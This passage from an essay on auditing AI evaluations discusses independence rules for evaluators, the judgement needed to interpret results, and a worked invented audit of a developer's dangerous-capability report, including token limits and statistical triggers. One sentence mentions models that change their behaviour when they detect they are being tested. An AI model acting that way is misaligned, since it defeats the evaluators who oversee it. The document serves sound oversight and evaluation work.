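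Minimum conditions can also have gaps that become obvious only when somebody tries to exploit them. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his invented example, a man founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The man also worries that a critical evaluation would lose him future access to the company's models, a problem Bak-Coleman thinks the conditions can't address. A reviewer asked simply whether the man was independent would quickly conclude that he was not.

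Even a complete floor of required practices would leave the hardest question, how to interpret the results, to judgement. The government network's guidance excludes interpretation. The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*, an interview with David Manheim of AI Evaluation Consensus, covers common failures, including unclear reporting and models that change their behaviour when they detect that they are being tested. A required practice can largely fix unclear reporting. It can also require developers to look for signs that a model detected a test, but somebody still has to decide how much those signs weaken the result.

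Somebody also has to judge the explanations. "We did not log abandoned runs because our software deleted them" may be true, but the auditor still cannot rule out cherry-picking. The developer should then not be allowed to rely on any conclusion that depends on those logs, because otherwise explaining would always be easier than complying.

### The invented report from start to finish

A full procedure for the invented report could start with the auditor recording which versions of the model and report it is judging, and fixing the statistical tests and their limits, before it runs anything. The auditor would also separate the score, the claim about the model's ability and the conclusion about risk.

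The auditor then checks the floor. The developer hands over its harness, its result on each task and the log of its only run. It also discloses the limit of two million tokens per task in its report. The auditor compares the log with the developer's computing bills and finds no sign of other runs. The developer has not edited records or swapped the model, so nothing triggers an automatic failure.

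Next come the numerical triggers, any one of which is enough to start an inquiry:

| Trigger | Result for the invented report | Inquiry? |
|---|---|---|
| The paired test gives a z above 1.96 | 2.3 | Yes |
| The upper limit of the auditor's score reaches the action level of 50% | 53.8% | Yes |
| The developer's score would reach 50% if every run that hit the token limit had succeeded | 82 + 30 = 112 tasks, or 56% | Yes |

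The last trigger doesn't assume that all 30 of those runs would have succeeded, only that the developer's conclusion depends on them.

The developer now has to explain the gap. Its engineers find that their harness marked a task as failed whenever the connection to a practice target dropped, while the auditor's harness tried again. The auditor tests this explanation by running the developer's harness, and the model solves 84 tasks, or 42%. The reported 41% was therefore accurate for the set-up the developer described, but it was a poor measure of what the model could do, because a real attacker would reconnect.

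A reviewer then examines the claim about ability. In the auditor's own run, the model failed 104 tasks, reaching the token limit on 26 of them. The auditor lets these 26 runs continue from where they stopped, up to 50 million tokens. Restarting them would inflate the score by giving the model a second chance at only tasks it had failed. At the UK AI Security Institute's average price of about $10 per run, continuing the runs costs at most about $260. The model solves 11 more tasks, bringing its total to 107, or 53.5%.

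Two reviewers write their verdicts separately before they compare them. They can accept the score if the developer describes the fault in its harness, but they reject the claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The developer could have discovered the problem at the time, since its log contained 30 runs that had stopped at the token limit, and continuing them would have cost about $300. A leading expert would have checked those runs before making the claim. The conclusion that ordinary safeguards are enough relied on that claim, so the developer has to adopt stronger safeguards or make a new argument.

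If the model had solved only two of the 26 tasks, the total would have been 98, or 49%. The reviewers could not then have said that it had reached the action level, but the upper limit of the score would have been about 55%. They would have judged the claim about ability "not established".

A flat tolerance alone, whether five points or ten, would not have revealed the problem with the token limit. If both sides had used the same harness from the start, their scores would probably have been almost identical, and only the trigger for runs that hit the token limit would have been certain to start an inquiry.
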